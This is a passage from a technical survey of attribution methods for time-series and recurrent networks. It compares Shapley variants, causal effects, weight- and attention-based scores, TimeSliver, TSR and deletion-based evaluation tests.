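KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and the gradient methods all distinguish f₁ from f₂. They give x(1) no credit for acting through x(2), which contradicts the paper's main claim about correlation over time. According to one of its theorems, SHAP must credit x(1) under f₁ whichever kind of replacement it uses, but this is true only for conditional replacement. The proof in the appendix relies on the change in the expected forecast when only x(1) is known, which KernelSHAP with marginal replacement does not compute.

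The difference is clearest in a single case. Let b = 1 and g = d = 0.5, let x(1) and the noise have mean 0 and variance 1, and take x(1) = 2 and x(2) = 1. The score for x(1) is then:

| Score for x(1) | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley value | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Conditional Shapley value | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Change when x(1) is redrawn to fit x(2) | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Conditional Shapley values give f₁ and f₃ the same score, as on-manifold evaluation requires, but they credit x(1) for the information it carries about x(2). Only the method in the last row meets both conditions. It also uses conditional replacement, but it always removes x(1) alone, never together with x(2). "Conditional attribution" can therefore refer to a method that gives indirect credit or to one that doesn't.

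The remaining failure of KernelSHAP and the gradients, on f₃, depends on the exact link between the inputs. If x(2) = d x(1) without noise, each input determines the other. Conditional separation then requires a score of zero for x(2) as well, so neither input gets credit for a forecast that varies with them. The paper nevertheless draws an arrow from x(2) to the forecast, which its own definition rules out. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give a similar example in which the output is the average of two identical inputs, and each is irrelevant once the other is known. They also prove that when the inputs fully determine the output, as in a network, an input is relevant under the conditional criterion exactly when the function uses it, provided that the other inputs do not determine that input and some technical conditions hold.

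If the link had even a little noise, x(1) would affect f₃ for a given x(2), so by the paper's criterion x(1) should get credit. The score of 0.20 would then be a correct detection instead of an error, although the forecasts would barely change.

A defender of marginal scores can add that f₃ does use x(1). With the numbers above, f₁ and f₃ both forecast 1. If a faulty sensor reported x(1) as 4 while x(2) stayed at 1, f₁ would still forecast 1, but f₃ would forecast 0.5. An engineer would want to know this before installing the model. An opponent can reply that the training data cannot determine g in f₃, since every value of g fits equally well. The score for x(1) may then reflect an accident of training instead of anything the model learned.

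FIT, WinIT and Dynamask avoid the error on f₃, and the paper describes them as the most promising starting point. But FIT and WinIT miss the direct influence of x(1) in f₂, so on this test they do no better than a method that always returns zero. Dynamask passes with a score of 0.01, although the paper counts the same score as an error for TS-MULE on f₁. The paper proposes storing a separate score for each combination of source variable, target variable and time lag, but leaves open how to compute scores that meet both conditions.

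### Causal effects inside a recurrent network

None of these scores measures the causal effect of an input in the world. Raskutti and colleagues consider a chain in which X causes M and M causes Y. Changing X changes Y, but once M is known, X adds no information about Y, so X is irrelevant under the conditional criterion. Conditional Shapley values would give X credit, but they would also do so if X and M merely had a common cause and changing X had no effect on Y. Distinguishing these two cases requires knowing how the data arise.

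Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, limit the question to causes inside the network. They define the average causal effect of setting an input x to the value α as

ACE(α) = E[y | do(x = α)] − baseline

"Do" means setting x to α while the other inputs vary as usual, and E is the average output. The baseline is the same average over all values of x in its range. Apart from the baseline, the method is marginal replacement of every input except x. To avoid running the network on many samples, the researchers approximate the average output with a second-order Taylor expansion, which needs only the means and covariances of the inputs.

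Chattopadhyay and colleagues see it as an advantage that their score for one input does not depend on the values of the others. For the product a × b with a baseline of 2 for both, integrated gradients credits a = 3 with 3.5 when b is 5 and 51 when b is 100. They call this misleading because a is the same in both cases, but raising a from 2 to 3 does add 5 to the product in one case and 100 in the other. Their score describes what a = 3 does on average, so it is less suited to explaining a single prediction. Like the first-order Sobol index, it also gives a gate no credit if the stored value it multiplies averages zero.

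A recurrent network that only receives measured data can be unrolled and treated like any other network. The calculation changes when the network's outputs become its next inputs, as in a forecast over many steps. Suppose a network forecasts the next value as 0.8 times the latest one. If step 2 is measured, changing x(1) has no effect on the forecast for step 3. If the network's own forecast replaces the measurement, raising x(1) by 1 raises the forecast for step 2 by 0.8 and the forecast for step 3 by 0.64. x(1) affects the step 3 forecast only through a later input, but the network produces that input. Holding it fixed would remove part of the model's behaviour, so even a score that is true to the model should include the indirect effect.

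In this case, changing x(1) alters everything that follows, so the means and covariances of the original data no longer apply. Chattopadhyay and colleagues set the chosen entry to α in every training sequence, let the network generate the rest, and estimate the means and covariances from these runs.

They tested the method without feedback on a GRU with a single hidden unit, which classified sequences with 98.94% accuracy. Only the first three entries determined the correct class. The causal method scored them 0.48, 0.72 and 0, and integrated gradients scored them 0.51, 0.28 and 0.2. Replacing the first entry with noise in a million sequences changed 1,956 predictions, while replacing the second changed 9 and replacing the third changed none. This supports the causal method's zero for the third entry. But it also suggests that the first entry matters far more than the second, and only integrated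 gradients ranked them in that order.

The feedback test used an LSTM that learned aircraft trajectories. In one flight, the pilot could not brake in time on a slippery runway. The method traced the lateral acceleration one minute after touchdown to acceleration, pitch and roll in the preceding seven seconds, which agreed with the flight data report. A normal flight showed no such pattern. Integrated gradients did not clearly separate the two flights, but a single pair of flights is weak evidence for either method.

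*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) adds connections between the inputs so that a network learns indirect effects during training. On synthetic and real data, the learned effects were closer to the true ones than those from existing methods. However, the method requires training a different network, so it doesn't explain an existing one.

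### Granger causality

Clive Granger's 1969 definition of causality is about the data and does not require a particular network. A variable X "Granger-causes" Y if adding the past of X to the past of Y improves forecasts of Y. To test this, an analyst compares forecasts made with and without X, usually from two separately fitted models.

A network may ignore a variable that Granger-causes its target, for example because another input contains the same information. It may also fit noise in the training data and so use a variable with no predictive value. A high attribution score is therefore not evidence of Granger causality, nor does Granger causality show that a given network uses the variable.

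It does not establish a cause in the ordinary sense either. A falling barometer improves the forecast of a storm, but forcing the needle down would not cause a storm. If the comparison also includes past values of other variables, redundancy causes the same problem as in f₃. With two identical barometers, neither improves a forecast that already uses the other.

### Finding the sensor behind an anomaly

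In industrial monitoring, a model assigns each window of recent readings an anomaly score, and operators need to know which sensor to check. A reading may be normal in itself but wrong for the current state of the plant, which is an argument for conditional replacement. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, score each sensor as follows:

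1. Leave the sensor out and find the three normal windows in which the other sensors behave most like they do now.
2. Replace the sensor's readings with its readings from each of these windows.
3. Run the detector again and average the fall in the anomaly score.

Comparing raw windows of 50 time steps from dozens of sensors is unreliable, so the method first compresses each window to a few numbers. One version uses a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress and reconstruct data. The other uses UMAP, a technique that keeps similar windows close together.

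Mishra and colleagues also prove that the conditional and marginal scores differ by at most the detector's maximum steepness times the distance between the two distributions of replacement values. If a sensor is independent of the others, the distributions are the same and so are the scores.

They tested the method on SWaT, a small water treatment plant with 51 sensors and actuators that researchers attacked on purpose, and on MSDS, which has 10 measurements from a distributed computer system. The table shows the average share of the sensors at fault that each method ranked in its top three:

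| Method | SWaT, VAE detector | SWaT, LSTM detector | MSDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional, VAE search | 0.537 | 0.490 | 0.948 |
| Conditional, UMAP search | 0.481 | 0.462 | 0.956 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.407 | 0.915 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.311 |

AERCA, a method based on Granger causality, reached 0.290 on SWaT and 0.908 on MSDS. KernelSHAP did about as well on SWaT as picking three sensors at random. Every method has a perfect top-ten score on MSDS, but only because the dataset has ten variables.

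The lead over ShaTS is not clear evidence for conditional replacement, because the methods also differ in other ways. A direct test would change only the replacement windows, drawing them at random. Mishra and colleagues made this comparison but show only one example, in which random windows spread the attribution over more sensors. Window length also matters about as much as the choice between these two methods. With the VAE search, the result on SWaT was 0.592 for windows of 5 steps and 0.287 for windows of 500.

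For 14 of the 36 attacks listed, the VAE version ranked none of the sensors at fault in the top three. One possible reason is that a fault can spread. If a stuck valve changes the flow, the pressure and the water level together, each reading may fit the others, so replacing any one to match the rest would change little.

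## Can importance be read from the model's own weights?

The methods described so far change a network's inputs or trace gradients and relevance back through it. An approach that needs less computation is to use numbers the network already has: the weights it learned in training, the attention weights it computes for each sequence, or the activations of its hidden units.

### Products of learned weights

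The oldest methods multiply the weights along each path from input to output. David Garson published one in 1991 for networks with a single hidden layer, and Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, tested it against a simpler product of their own. Suppose that input i feeds hidden unit j with weight w_ij, and unit j feeds the output with weight v_j. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021), in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks*, give the two scores for input i as

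Garson: Σ_j ( |w_ij v_j| / Σ_k |w_kj v_j| )

Olden: Σ_j w_ij v_j

In Garson's formula, v_j appears in every term of the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. Every hidden unit then counts equally, even one with almost no effect on the output.

Olden's formula keeps the output weights and the signs. If the hidden units are linear, its scores equal the sensitivities. But the formula leaves out all biases and activation functions, as *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) points out. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x by summing the outputs of two ReLU units, which turn negative values into zero. One unit receives x and the other −x. Olden's formula gives x a score of 1 − 1 = 0, although x alone determines the output.

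On simulated data with known relationships, Olden's formula ranked the inputs with an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ranking, compared with 0.28 to 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method did worst, although ecologists used it most.

Neither Olden's formula nor Garson's uses recurrent weights. For a network with inputs u and v, hidden units a(t) = 0.99 a(t−1) + u(t) and b(t) = 2 v(t), and output a(T) + b(T), Olden's formula gives v twice the score of u, and Garson's gives them equal scores. But a accumulates u over many steps, while b depends only on the latest v. If all input values are independent with variance 1, u accounts for 92% of the output's variance after 100 steps.

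A recurrent network also uses the same input weights at every step, so these products cannot show when a variable mattered. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes could compare time steps only because their network is not recurrent. It forecasts radon levels in an underground laboratory from the last 12 weekly values, which it receives as separate inputs with separate weights. The latest week scored highest under both formulas, but Olden's scores fell more steeply for older weeks.

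In an LSTM, each variable has separate input weights for the cell input and for each gate. *Decoding Working Memory Load from EEG with LSTM Networks* (2019) averages the absolute values of these weights for each gate and maps the averages onto 128 scalp electrodes. The stated reason is that an electrode with larger weights can influence the classification more. However, the averages don't measure how the gate affects the output. They also depend on the signal's units. Values in microvolts are 1,000 times larger than in millivolts, so the input weights must be 1,000 times smaller to produce the same output.

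*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) proves that multiplying the absolute values of the weights through all later layers gives an upper limit on the output's sensitivity to a hidden unit. A small product therefore rules out high sensitivity, but sensitivity can still be low when the product is large. In an unrolled recurrent network, the limit quickly becomes useless. With 50 hidden units and every recurrent weight at an absolute value of 0.1, it grows fivefold at each step, or about ten-million-fold over ten steps.

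*DeepLINK-T* (Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes weight-based scores more reliable by adding a control. Each variable gets an artificial copy, called a knockoff, that has the same statistical relations to the other variables but adds no information about the target. An LSTM receives both, and its learned weights determine a score that is positive if the real variable outweighs its knockoff. For a useless variable, positive and negative scores are equally likely, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many large positive ones are due to chance. If ten variables score above 3 and one scores below −3, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 1)/10, or 20%. In simulations, the method kept the share of false discoveries under control. But it requires training a new LSTM on the doubled inputs, so it cannot explain an existing network. It also selects variables for a whole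 dataset, so it cannot explain a single prediction.

### Attention over time steps

Learned weights stay the same for every input, but a network with attention computes new attention weights for each sequence. In a typical text classifier, an LSTM produces a hidden state h(t) for every word, and a small network scores each hidden state. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights a(t). The classifier computes its output from the weighted average Σ a(t) h(t).

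The weight a(t) does not measure the importance of word t alone, because it multiplies h(t), which also contains traces of earlier words, and of later ones if the network reads in both directions. If the last hidden state summarises the whole text, a weight of 1 on that state does not identify the words that mattered. Input-cell attention, described in the section on gradients, weights the inputs instead, but an LSTM then processes the result.

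### RETAIN

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, reverse the usual design. Recurrent networks compute only the weights, and the inputs reach the output through a weighted sum. Their model predicts illness from a patient's visits, where each visit x(j) is a list of ones and zeros for medical codes such as diagnoses and drugs:

1. Multiply each visit by a matrix E to get a shorter vector, v(j) = E x(j).
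2. Run a recurrent network over these vectors from the latest visit to the earliest, and use a softmax to turn its hidden states into one weight a(j) per visit.
3. Run a second recurrent network in the same order. It produces a vector β(j) for each visit, with one value between −1 and 1 for each component of v(j).
4. Add up the weighted visits: c = Σ_j a(j) β(j) ⊙ v(j).
5. Compute W c + b, and apply a sigmoid to get the probability of the diagnosis.

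Since E x(j) is a sum with one term per code, so is W c. The contribution of code k at visit j is

ω(j,k) = a(j) W (β(j) ⊙ E_k) x(j,k)

where E_k is column k of E. The contributions add up exactly to the output before the sigmoid, apart from the constant b. They can be negative, which a(j) alone cannot.

Choi and colleagues compare the backward order to the way a doctor starts with the most recent visit. Reading backwards also lets later visits affect the β of earlier ones. If the networks read forwards, the first visit would get the same β in every prediction.

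They tested RETAIN on 3,884 patients with heart failure and 28,903 without, using 18 months of records. The area under the curve was 0.8705 for RETAIN, 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.790 for a logistic regression on counts of codes. RETAIN therefore matched the ordinary network's accuracy on this task, although it needed about 30 passes through the training data instead of about 10.

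The formula is exact only if the weights a(j) and β(j) stay fixed, but both depend on the inputs. One patient in the test data had early visits for skin problems, which contributed little, and later ones for heart disease. When Choi and colleagues added two drugs for irregular heartbeat to the record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs' own contributions were negative, but they leave out the effect of the drugs on the weights, which lowered the contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit.

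Suppose a record has one visit, where irregular heartbeat contributes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Adding a drug lowers the weight from 0.8 to 0.5 and adds a term of −0.1, so the output falls to 0.5 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.9. RETAIN gives the drug a contribution of −0.1, although adding it lowers the output by 0.7. The weights act as gates, and holding them fixed gives all the credit to the signal, as the signal-takes-all rule does in relevance propagation. The softmax also makes the a(j) add up to 1, so an extra visit reduces the weights of the others even if its codes are irrelevant.

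### The dispute over attention in text classifiers

Most attention models don't have RETAIN's direct path from input to output, so users often rely on the attention weights alone. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) tested whether this is justified, mainly for LSTMs that read text in both directions.

They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance, the gradient and the change in the output when the word is left out. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings order every pair of words the same way and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. For film reviews from IMDb, τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leaving words out. Across all the classification tasks, the average τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47. When they replaced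 the LSTM with a layer that processes each word separately, these averages rose to between 0.65 and 0.81, which suggests that τ was low mostly because the LSTM's hidden states mix information from different words.

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that neither comparison measure is a gold standard. They held the attention weights fixed when computing gradients, so the gradients leave out a word's effect on those weights. But the two measures usually agreed with each other much better than attention agreed with either.

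Their other experiments changed a trained network's attention weights without changing its hidden states. They shuffled the weights 100 times and, separately, searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative review, the original attention highlighted "waste" and the altered attention highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Changing the weights often had little effect on the output for other texts too. However, it did alter positive predictions when the task was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words are decisive.

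This can happen when many hidden states carry the same evidence. If all the hidden states were identical, any set of attention weights would give the same average. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) repeated the tests on clinical notes and also found only a modest correlation between attention and gradients for an LSTM.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the conclusions Jain and Wallace drew from changing the attention weights. A trained component computes these weights, but Jain and Wallace replaced its output separately for each text, without showing that any single model would produce the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that a second possible explanation does not make the first one false.

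They first checked whether the networks needed attention by retraining them with equal weights on all words. For two news tasks, the F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks, since attention cannot explain much in a network that does about as well without it. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points. For patients without diabetes, attention already varied widely between these networks, so finding another pattern there is unremarkable.

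They then trained an "adversary", a complete LSTM that imitates the original's predictions on all texts but moves its attention as far away as it can. To find out whether attention marks useful words, they also trained a simple network that processes each word without its context, and gave it various sets of weights. The table shows the F1 scores for two medical tasks, short film-review sentences (SST) and full reviews (IMDb):

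| Network and weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, own attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Adversary, own attention | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Word-by-word, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Word-by-word, own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Word-by-word, LSTM's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
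| Word-by-word, adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The word-by-word network did better with the LSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's attention tends to mark words that help with the task. But this doesn't show that the LSTM relied on those words as much as its attention weights indicate.

The adversary supports Jain and Wallace's view more than Wiegreffe and Pinter allow. On IMDb it classifies as well as the original model, but the words it gives high attention are poor guides for a network without context. The hidden states at those words most likely hold evidence from elsewhere in the review. A word can therefore matter very little even when its hidden state receives high attention.

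Wiegreffe and Pinter confirm that adversaries exist, although a single model could not move its attention as far as a search run separately on each text. They conclude that the answer depends on whether an explanation should be plausible to a reader or faithful to the model's computation. Attribution requires a faithful explanation, and the two papers largely agree on whether attention provides one. Their evidence covers only a few simple kinds of attention, and Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only tasks with two classes.

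More recent results for transformers point the same way. In *TimeSliver*, Pandey, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026) tested attention weights on four synthetic time-series datasets where the important time steps are known. The weights identified these steps no better than random scores did, with an AUPRC between 0.08 and 0.35. Combining attention with gradients raised the AUPRC to between 0.54 and 0.67. So raw attention weights do not reliably rank inputs, even if they often mark useful words.

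### The implicit attention matrix of Mamba

A Mamba-type layer computes no attention weights, but unrolling its recurrence produces a similar matrix. In the notation of the first section, h(t) = α(t) h(t−1) + γ(t) B(t) x(t) and y(t) = C(t)ᵀ h(t), where α(t) acts as a forget gate. Substituting the first equation into itself gives

y(t) = Σ M(t,s) x(s), summed over all steps s up to t

M(t,s) = C(t)ᵀ B(s) × γ(s) × α(s+1) × … × α(t)

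M(t,s) is the coefficient of the input at step s in the output at step t. C(t)ᵀ B(s) is the dot product of a vector from the output step and one from the input step, much as in attention, and the α factors account for forgetting. Unlike softmax weights, the coefficients can be negative and need not add up to 1.

Suppose B, C and γ are always 1, α(2) = 0.9 and α(3) = 0.5. The coefficients for y(3) are then 0.45, 0.5 and 1. With inputs of 4, 1 and 0, the contributions are 1.8, 0.5 and 0, which add up to the output of 2.3. These contributions are exact, but like RETAIN's, they are calculated with the coefficients held fixed, so an input gets no credit for its effect on the coefficients.

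The matrix also covers only part of the layer. In the first two Mamba versions, a short convolution mixes neighbouring steps before the recurrence, so x(s) is not the layer's original input at step s. The matrix leaves out this convolution, the activation function after it, the output gate and a direct connection that bypasses the recurrence. Each layer also has a separate matrix for every channel or group of channels. In deeper layers, x(s) already contains information from earlier steps, the same problem that affects attention over an LSTM's hidden states. MambaLRP also holds the recurrence's coefficients fixed, but it carries relevance through the rest of the model to the actual inputs.

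### Scores from activations

Hosp (2025), in *DeepACTIF*, uses the activations of an LSTM instead of its weights. The score of a variable f is

s_f = μ_f / (σ_f + ε)

where μ_f and σ_f are the mean and standard deviation of the activations linked to that variable, over all sequences and time steps, and ε prevents division by zero. Hosp reasons that important variables produce strong and steady activations. The method needs no gradients, but it gives one score per variable for the whole dataset and does not locate importance in time.

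The formula does not include the output. An activation that stays between 0.89 and 0.91 scores very high, although an almost constant signal can hardly explain why predictions differ. The sign of an LSTM's hidden unit is also arbitrary, because reversing it and all the unit's outgoing weights turns a positive μ into a negative one but leaves every prediction the same. Each hidden unit also receives every variable, and Hosp says only that the link from activations back to variables relies on the layer's input connections.

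The tests used three eye-tracking datasets, where an LSTM estimates how far away a person is looking. Hosp retrained the LSTM on only the highest-ranked variables and measured its average error:

| Ranking | Top 10% | Top 40% |
|---|---|---|
| DeepACTIF, LSTM activations | 10.73 | 10.12 |
| DeepACTIF, input values | 23.79 | 11.37 |
| DeepLIFT, random baseline | 16.51 | 10.58 |
| Shuffling variables | 18.33 | 11.53 |
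| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 26.56 | 15.66 |

DeepLIFT is a propagation method that compares activations with those at a baseline. DeepACTIF had the lowest errors, but with the top 10% of variables, its advantage over integrated gradients with a zero baseline, shuffling and the fastest version of SHAP was not statistically significant. This contradicts the abstract, which reports significantly lower errors at every level. As in the test of TIME, the retrained LSTM is not the network being explained. DeepACTIF took about 6 seconds per person, compared with 9 for integrated gradients and 127 for shuffling. It leaves the network unchanged, so it does not reduce accuracy.

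### Building the decomposition into the model

TimeSliver replaces the recurrent network with one whose output is a sum over short segments of the sequence. The model works in four steps:

1. A convolution turns each segment, usually 4 to 10 time steps long, into a vector of learned features Q_k.
2. The model sorts every value into one of several bins, such as low, medium and high, and records how often each bin occurs in the segment. These frequencies form a second vector, Z_k.
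3. It multiplies every frequency by every learned feature and adds up the products over all segments: P_ij = Σ_k Z_ki Q_kj.
4. A linear layer with weights w_ij computes the score for each class from P.

The score for a class is therefore a constant plus one term per segment, which for segment k is Σ_ij w_ij Z_ki Q_kj. A segment's term depends only on its own values and, for some datasets, its position, whereas RETAIN's weights depend on the whole record. Changing one segment doesn't change the terms of segments that don't overlap it, so holding their coefficients fixed doesn't miss any effect of the change.

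The drawback is that the score cannot contain a product of two distant segments. Pandey and colleagues tested TimeSliver on a task based on such products, and it had a balanced accuracy of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for an LSTM and 0.77 for a convolutional network. They credit the layer after P for this result, but if that layer is linear, as the decomposition requires, it cannot create products between segments. The model also scores time steps, not the separate variables at each step.

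Pandey and colleagues separate positive from negative terms and rescale each group by its largest term, so their scores, unlike the plain sums, don't add up to the output. Omitting the separation lowered the AUPRC from 0.97 to 0.75 on one synthetic dataset and from 0.94 to 0.70 on another, but had little effect on the remaining two.

On the four synthetic datasets, AUPRC ranged from 0.94 to 0.99 for TimeSliver, 0.59 to 0.95 for TimeX++, and 0.36 to 0.73 for integrated gradients. But the researchers applied the other two methods to a convolutional network, while TimeSliver's scores were for its own predictions, so the gap reflects differences between the models as well as the methods. On recordings of brain activity, engine noise and animal sounds, the researchers retrained several networks on only the highest-ranked time steps, and TimeSliver's lead over the best competing method was about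 2% or less.

It had the highest average accuracy on 26 standard classification datasets, at 75.6%, compared with 74.3% for the next best models. On the brain recordings, however, its accuracy was 72%, compared with 78% for the convolutional network, and on the engine data it was 88%, compared with 92%.

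## How can one test whether the scores are right?

An attribution map can't be checked against the true importance of each input, because nobody knows what that is inside a trained network. Researchers who plant a signal in synthetic data know where the evidence is, but not which part of it the network uses. If the signal covers 100 entries and a network classifies every sequence correctly from 20 of them, a correct map would leave the other 80 blank, but a comparison with the planted signal would count those 80 as misses. The addition and subtraction tasks avoid this problem because an accurate network has to use both numbers. TempShap's planted copies of one signal do not, because a network can rely on either copy. The correct map also depends on how importance is defined. For example, DAG-faithfulness rules out the indirect credit that conditional Shapley values give.

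### Looking for a planted signal

In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) extended their earlier box experiment to 70 synthetic datasets, each with 50 variables and 50 time steps. They combined ten layouts of the signal with seven kinds of background, such as independent noise, noisy sine waves and series where each value depends on the previous one. In most layouts, as in the earlier experiment, the signal was a shift of 1 up or down, depending on the class. The box stayed in the middle or moved from sample to sample, and it covered either more than 35% or less than 10% of the entries. In other layouts, the signal was in most variables for a short time, or in a few variables at most time steps. In two layouts, the class depended only on the signal's position.

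They tested an ordinary LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a temporal convolutional network (TCN) and a transformer, and reported results only for networks that were more than 95% accurate. They applied ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and sampled Shapley values, and compared the resulting scores with random ones.

For each map, they masked the highest-scoring entries that together made up 10% of the total score, then 20%, and so on. Because they had generated the data, they could replace the masked entries with samples from the original distribution, which keeps the sequences closer to the training data than zeros would. The match is still imperfect because no training sequence contained a box with holes in it.

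They also measured precision and recall, weighted by the scores. If the top entries have scores of 5 and 3 inside the box and 2 outside it, the weighted precision is 8/10. Weighted recall is the top entries' share of the total score in the box. This definition is flawed because a map that gives one entry in the box a score of 10 and every other entry zero has perfect weighted recall, although it misses nearly the whole box.

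The LSTM's accuracy fell in much the same way whether Ismail and colleagues masked entries by score or at random. One reason may be that the LSTM behaves like the forgetful network from the section on gradients, where even a method that measures each entry's effect correctly would rank late noise first.

Across all the networks, the architecture affected precision and recall more than the attribution method did. Most methods found the right time steps but not the right variables, because they gave high scores to nearly every variable at an informative step. Gradients in a recurrent network tend to do this because the gradients for all variables at step t share the factor ∂y/∂h(t). When this factor is large, every variable with a sizeable input weight scores high. Ismail and colleagues leave the general cause open, but they found that the problem eased when they removed the distinction between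 time and variables. The TCN's maps for images of digits were readable when each image was fed in as one variable over 784 steps, but not when it was fed in as 28 variables over 28 steps.

The two kinds of test also disagreed. In most cases, the methods whose top entries caused the steepest fall in accuracy had the lowest precision and recall.

Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, object that the benchmark assumes a network uses all of the planted signal and nothing else. They add that a constant shift is too easy, since a network can detect it from an average without learning anything about time. In their own synthetic data, the network has to combine at least two variables and learn how values depend on each other over time.

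### Temporal saliency rescaling

Since the methods located time steps better than variables, Ismail and colleagues proposed scoring the two separately. Their procedure, temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the attribution map for the original sequence.
2. Set all variables at one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes in all its scores. The sum is the time score of that step. Repeat this for every step.
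3. At each step whose time score exceeds a threshold, mask the variables one at a time and add up the changes in the map in the same way. This gives each variable a feature score.
4. Multiply the time score by the feature score.

TSR improved the plain-gradient maps for a TCN, but they were still far from accurate. The area under the precision-recall curve rose from 0.331 to 0.399 for a box in the middle and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving box.

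TSR measures how much the map changes rather than how much the output changes. If the network is linear, its gradients are the same for every input, so TSR with plain gradients gives every entry a score of zero. With gradient times input, TSR distorts the contributions. In the first section's linear example, u(1) and v(2) each contributed 1 to the output. But v(2) shares its time step with u(2), which contributed 0.5, so the time score is 1 for step 1 and 1.5 for step 2. The final scores are 1 for u(1) and 1.5 for v(2).

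The procedure is also slow. With 50 variables and 50 steps, it needs 1,300 maps even if the threshold excludes half of the steps. A faster version masks each time step once and each variable's whole history once, which takes 100 maps, but it cannot show that a variable's importance changes over time. If u matters only at step 1 and v only at step 2, both steps get equal scores and so do both variables, so multiplying step scores by variable scores gives all four combinations the same result.

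*WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2025) keeps the multiplication but measures the change in the output instead of the change in the map. It replaces a whole time step with random values from a normal distribution to get the step's time score, and replaces each entry in the same way to get its feature score. For 96 hours of five variables, this takes 576 extra runs of the model. On a recurrent forecasting network called SegRNN, WinTSR took 2.5 minutes, compared with 725 minutes for TSR with integrated gradients. However, WinTSR can give variables scores that are too low when their effects cancel. If one variable raises the output by 1 and another lowers it by 1 at the same step, masking the whole step doesn't change the output. The step then gets the lowest possible time score, which lowers the scores of both variables.

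### Deletion tests and what fills the gaps

A deletion test needs no planted signal, so researchers can use it on real data. The main difficulty, as with occlusion, is choosing the replacement value. Suppose a network raises an alarm whenever a reading jumps by more than 3. If the readings are steady at 5, replacing any one of them with zero creates such a jump and triggers the alarm, even though the removed reading had no special importance.

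Turbé and colleagues deal with this shift in the data by corrupting random parts of the training sequences in the same way as the test does, so that the training data already contain such gaps. This makes the test fairer, but it cannot be used to check the maps of a network already trained without such corruption.

A deletion test can also be circular if it fills the gaps in the same way as the method, as the tests of SWING and TempShap did. Synthetic signals can favour a method too. *GroupSegment-SHAP* plants signals in groups of variables over stretches of time, the units its method scores, and concedes that this may favour the method. Using completeness as a test is an extreme case because, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes, every method that satisfies completeness by design passes automatically.

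One way to reduce the influence of the values that replace deleted entries is to delete entries in two orders, from the highest score down and from the lowest score up. The degradation score is the average gap between the two resulting curves of predicted probability. The general effect of the replacement is the same in both orders, so it largely cancels out. The degradation score ranges from −1 to 1 and should be clearly positive for a good map.

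Deletion does not test attributions equally well for every class, as Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) show in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*. Suppose a network assigns flat series to class 0. Replacing entries with zeros makes any series flatter, so the network keeps predicting class 0 whether the highest-scored or the lowest-scored entries are deleted first, and even a perfect attribution map gets a degradation score near zero.

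Baer and colleagues subtract a penalty from the degradation score equal to half the difference between the two classes' average scores. When both classes have the same number of samples, the result is the lower of the two averages. On FordB, a standard two-class dataset, occlusion had a degradation score of 0.103 with zeros as the replacement, and the penalty lowered it to 0.015. The class averages were therefore about 0.19 and 0.015, so nearly all of the original score came from one class. The networks in this experiment were convolutional, but the same imbalance can occur in any classifier that associates the replacement value with a class.

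A follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), planted patterns in noise and judged the maps both by deletion and by the patterns' known positions. The pattern for class 1 was either twice as strong or twice as long as the one for class 0. The maps were better for class 1 in seven of eight datasets when judged by the known positions, but better for class 0 in six of eight when judged by deletion. For individual sequences, the average correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29.

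The known positions may be the wrong standard for class 0. A network can recognise class 1 by its strong pattern and predict class 0 when it finds no strong pattern. The evidence for class 0 is then an absence, which has no particular position in the sequence. Baer and colleagues also point out that a network may detect a raised level from its edges, in which case a correct map would not cover the whole pattern.

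### How a ranking can flip with the metric

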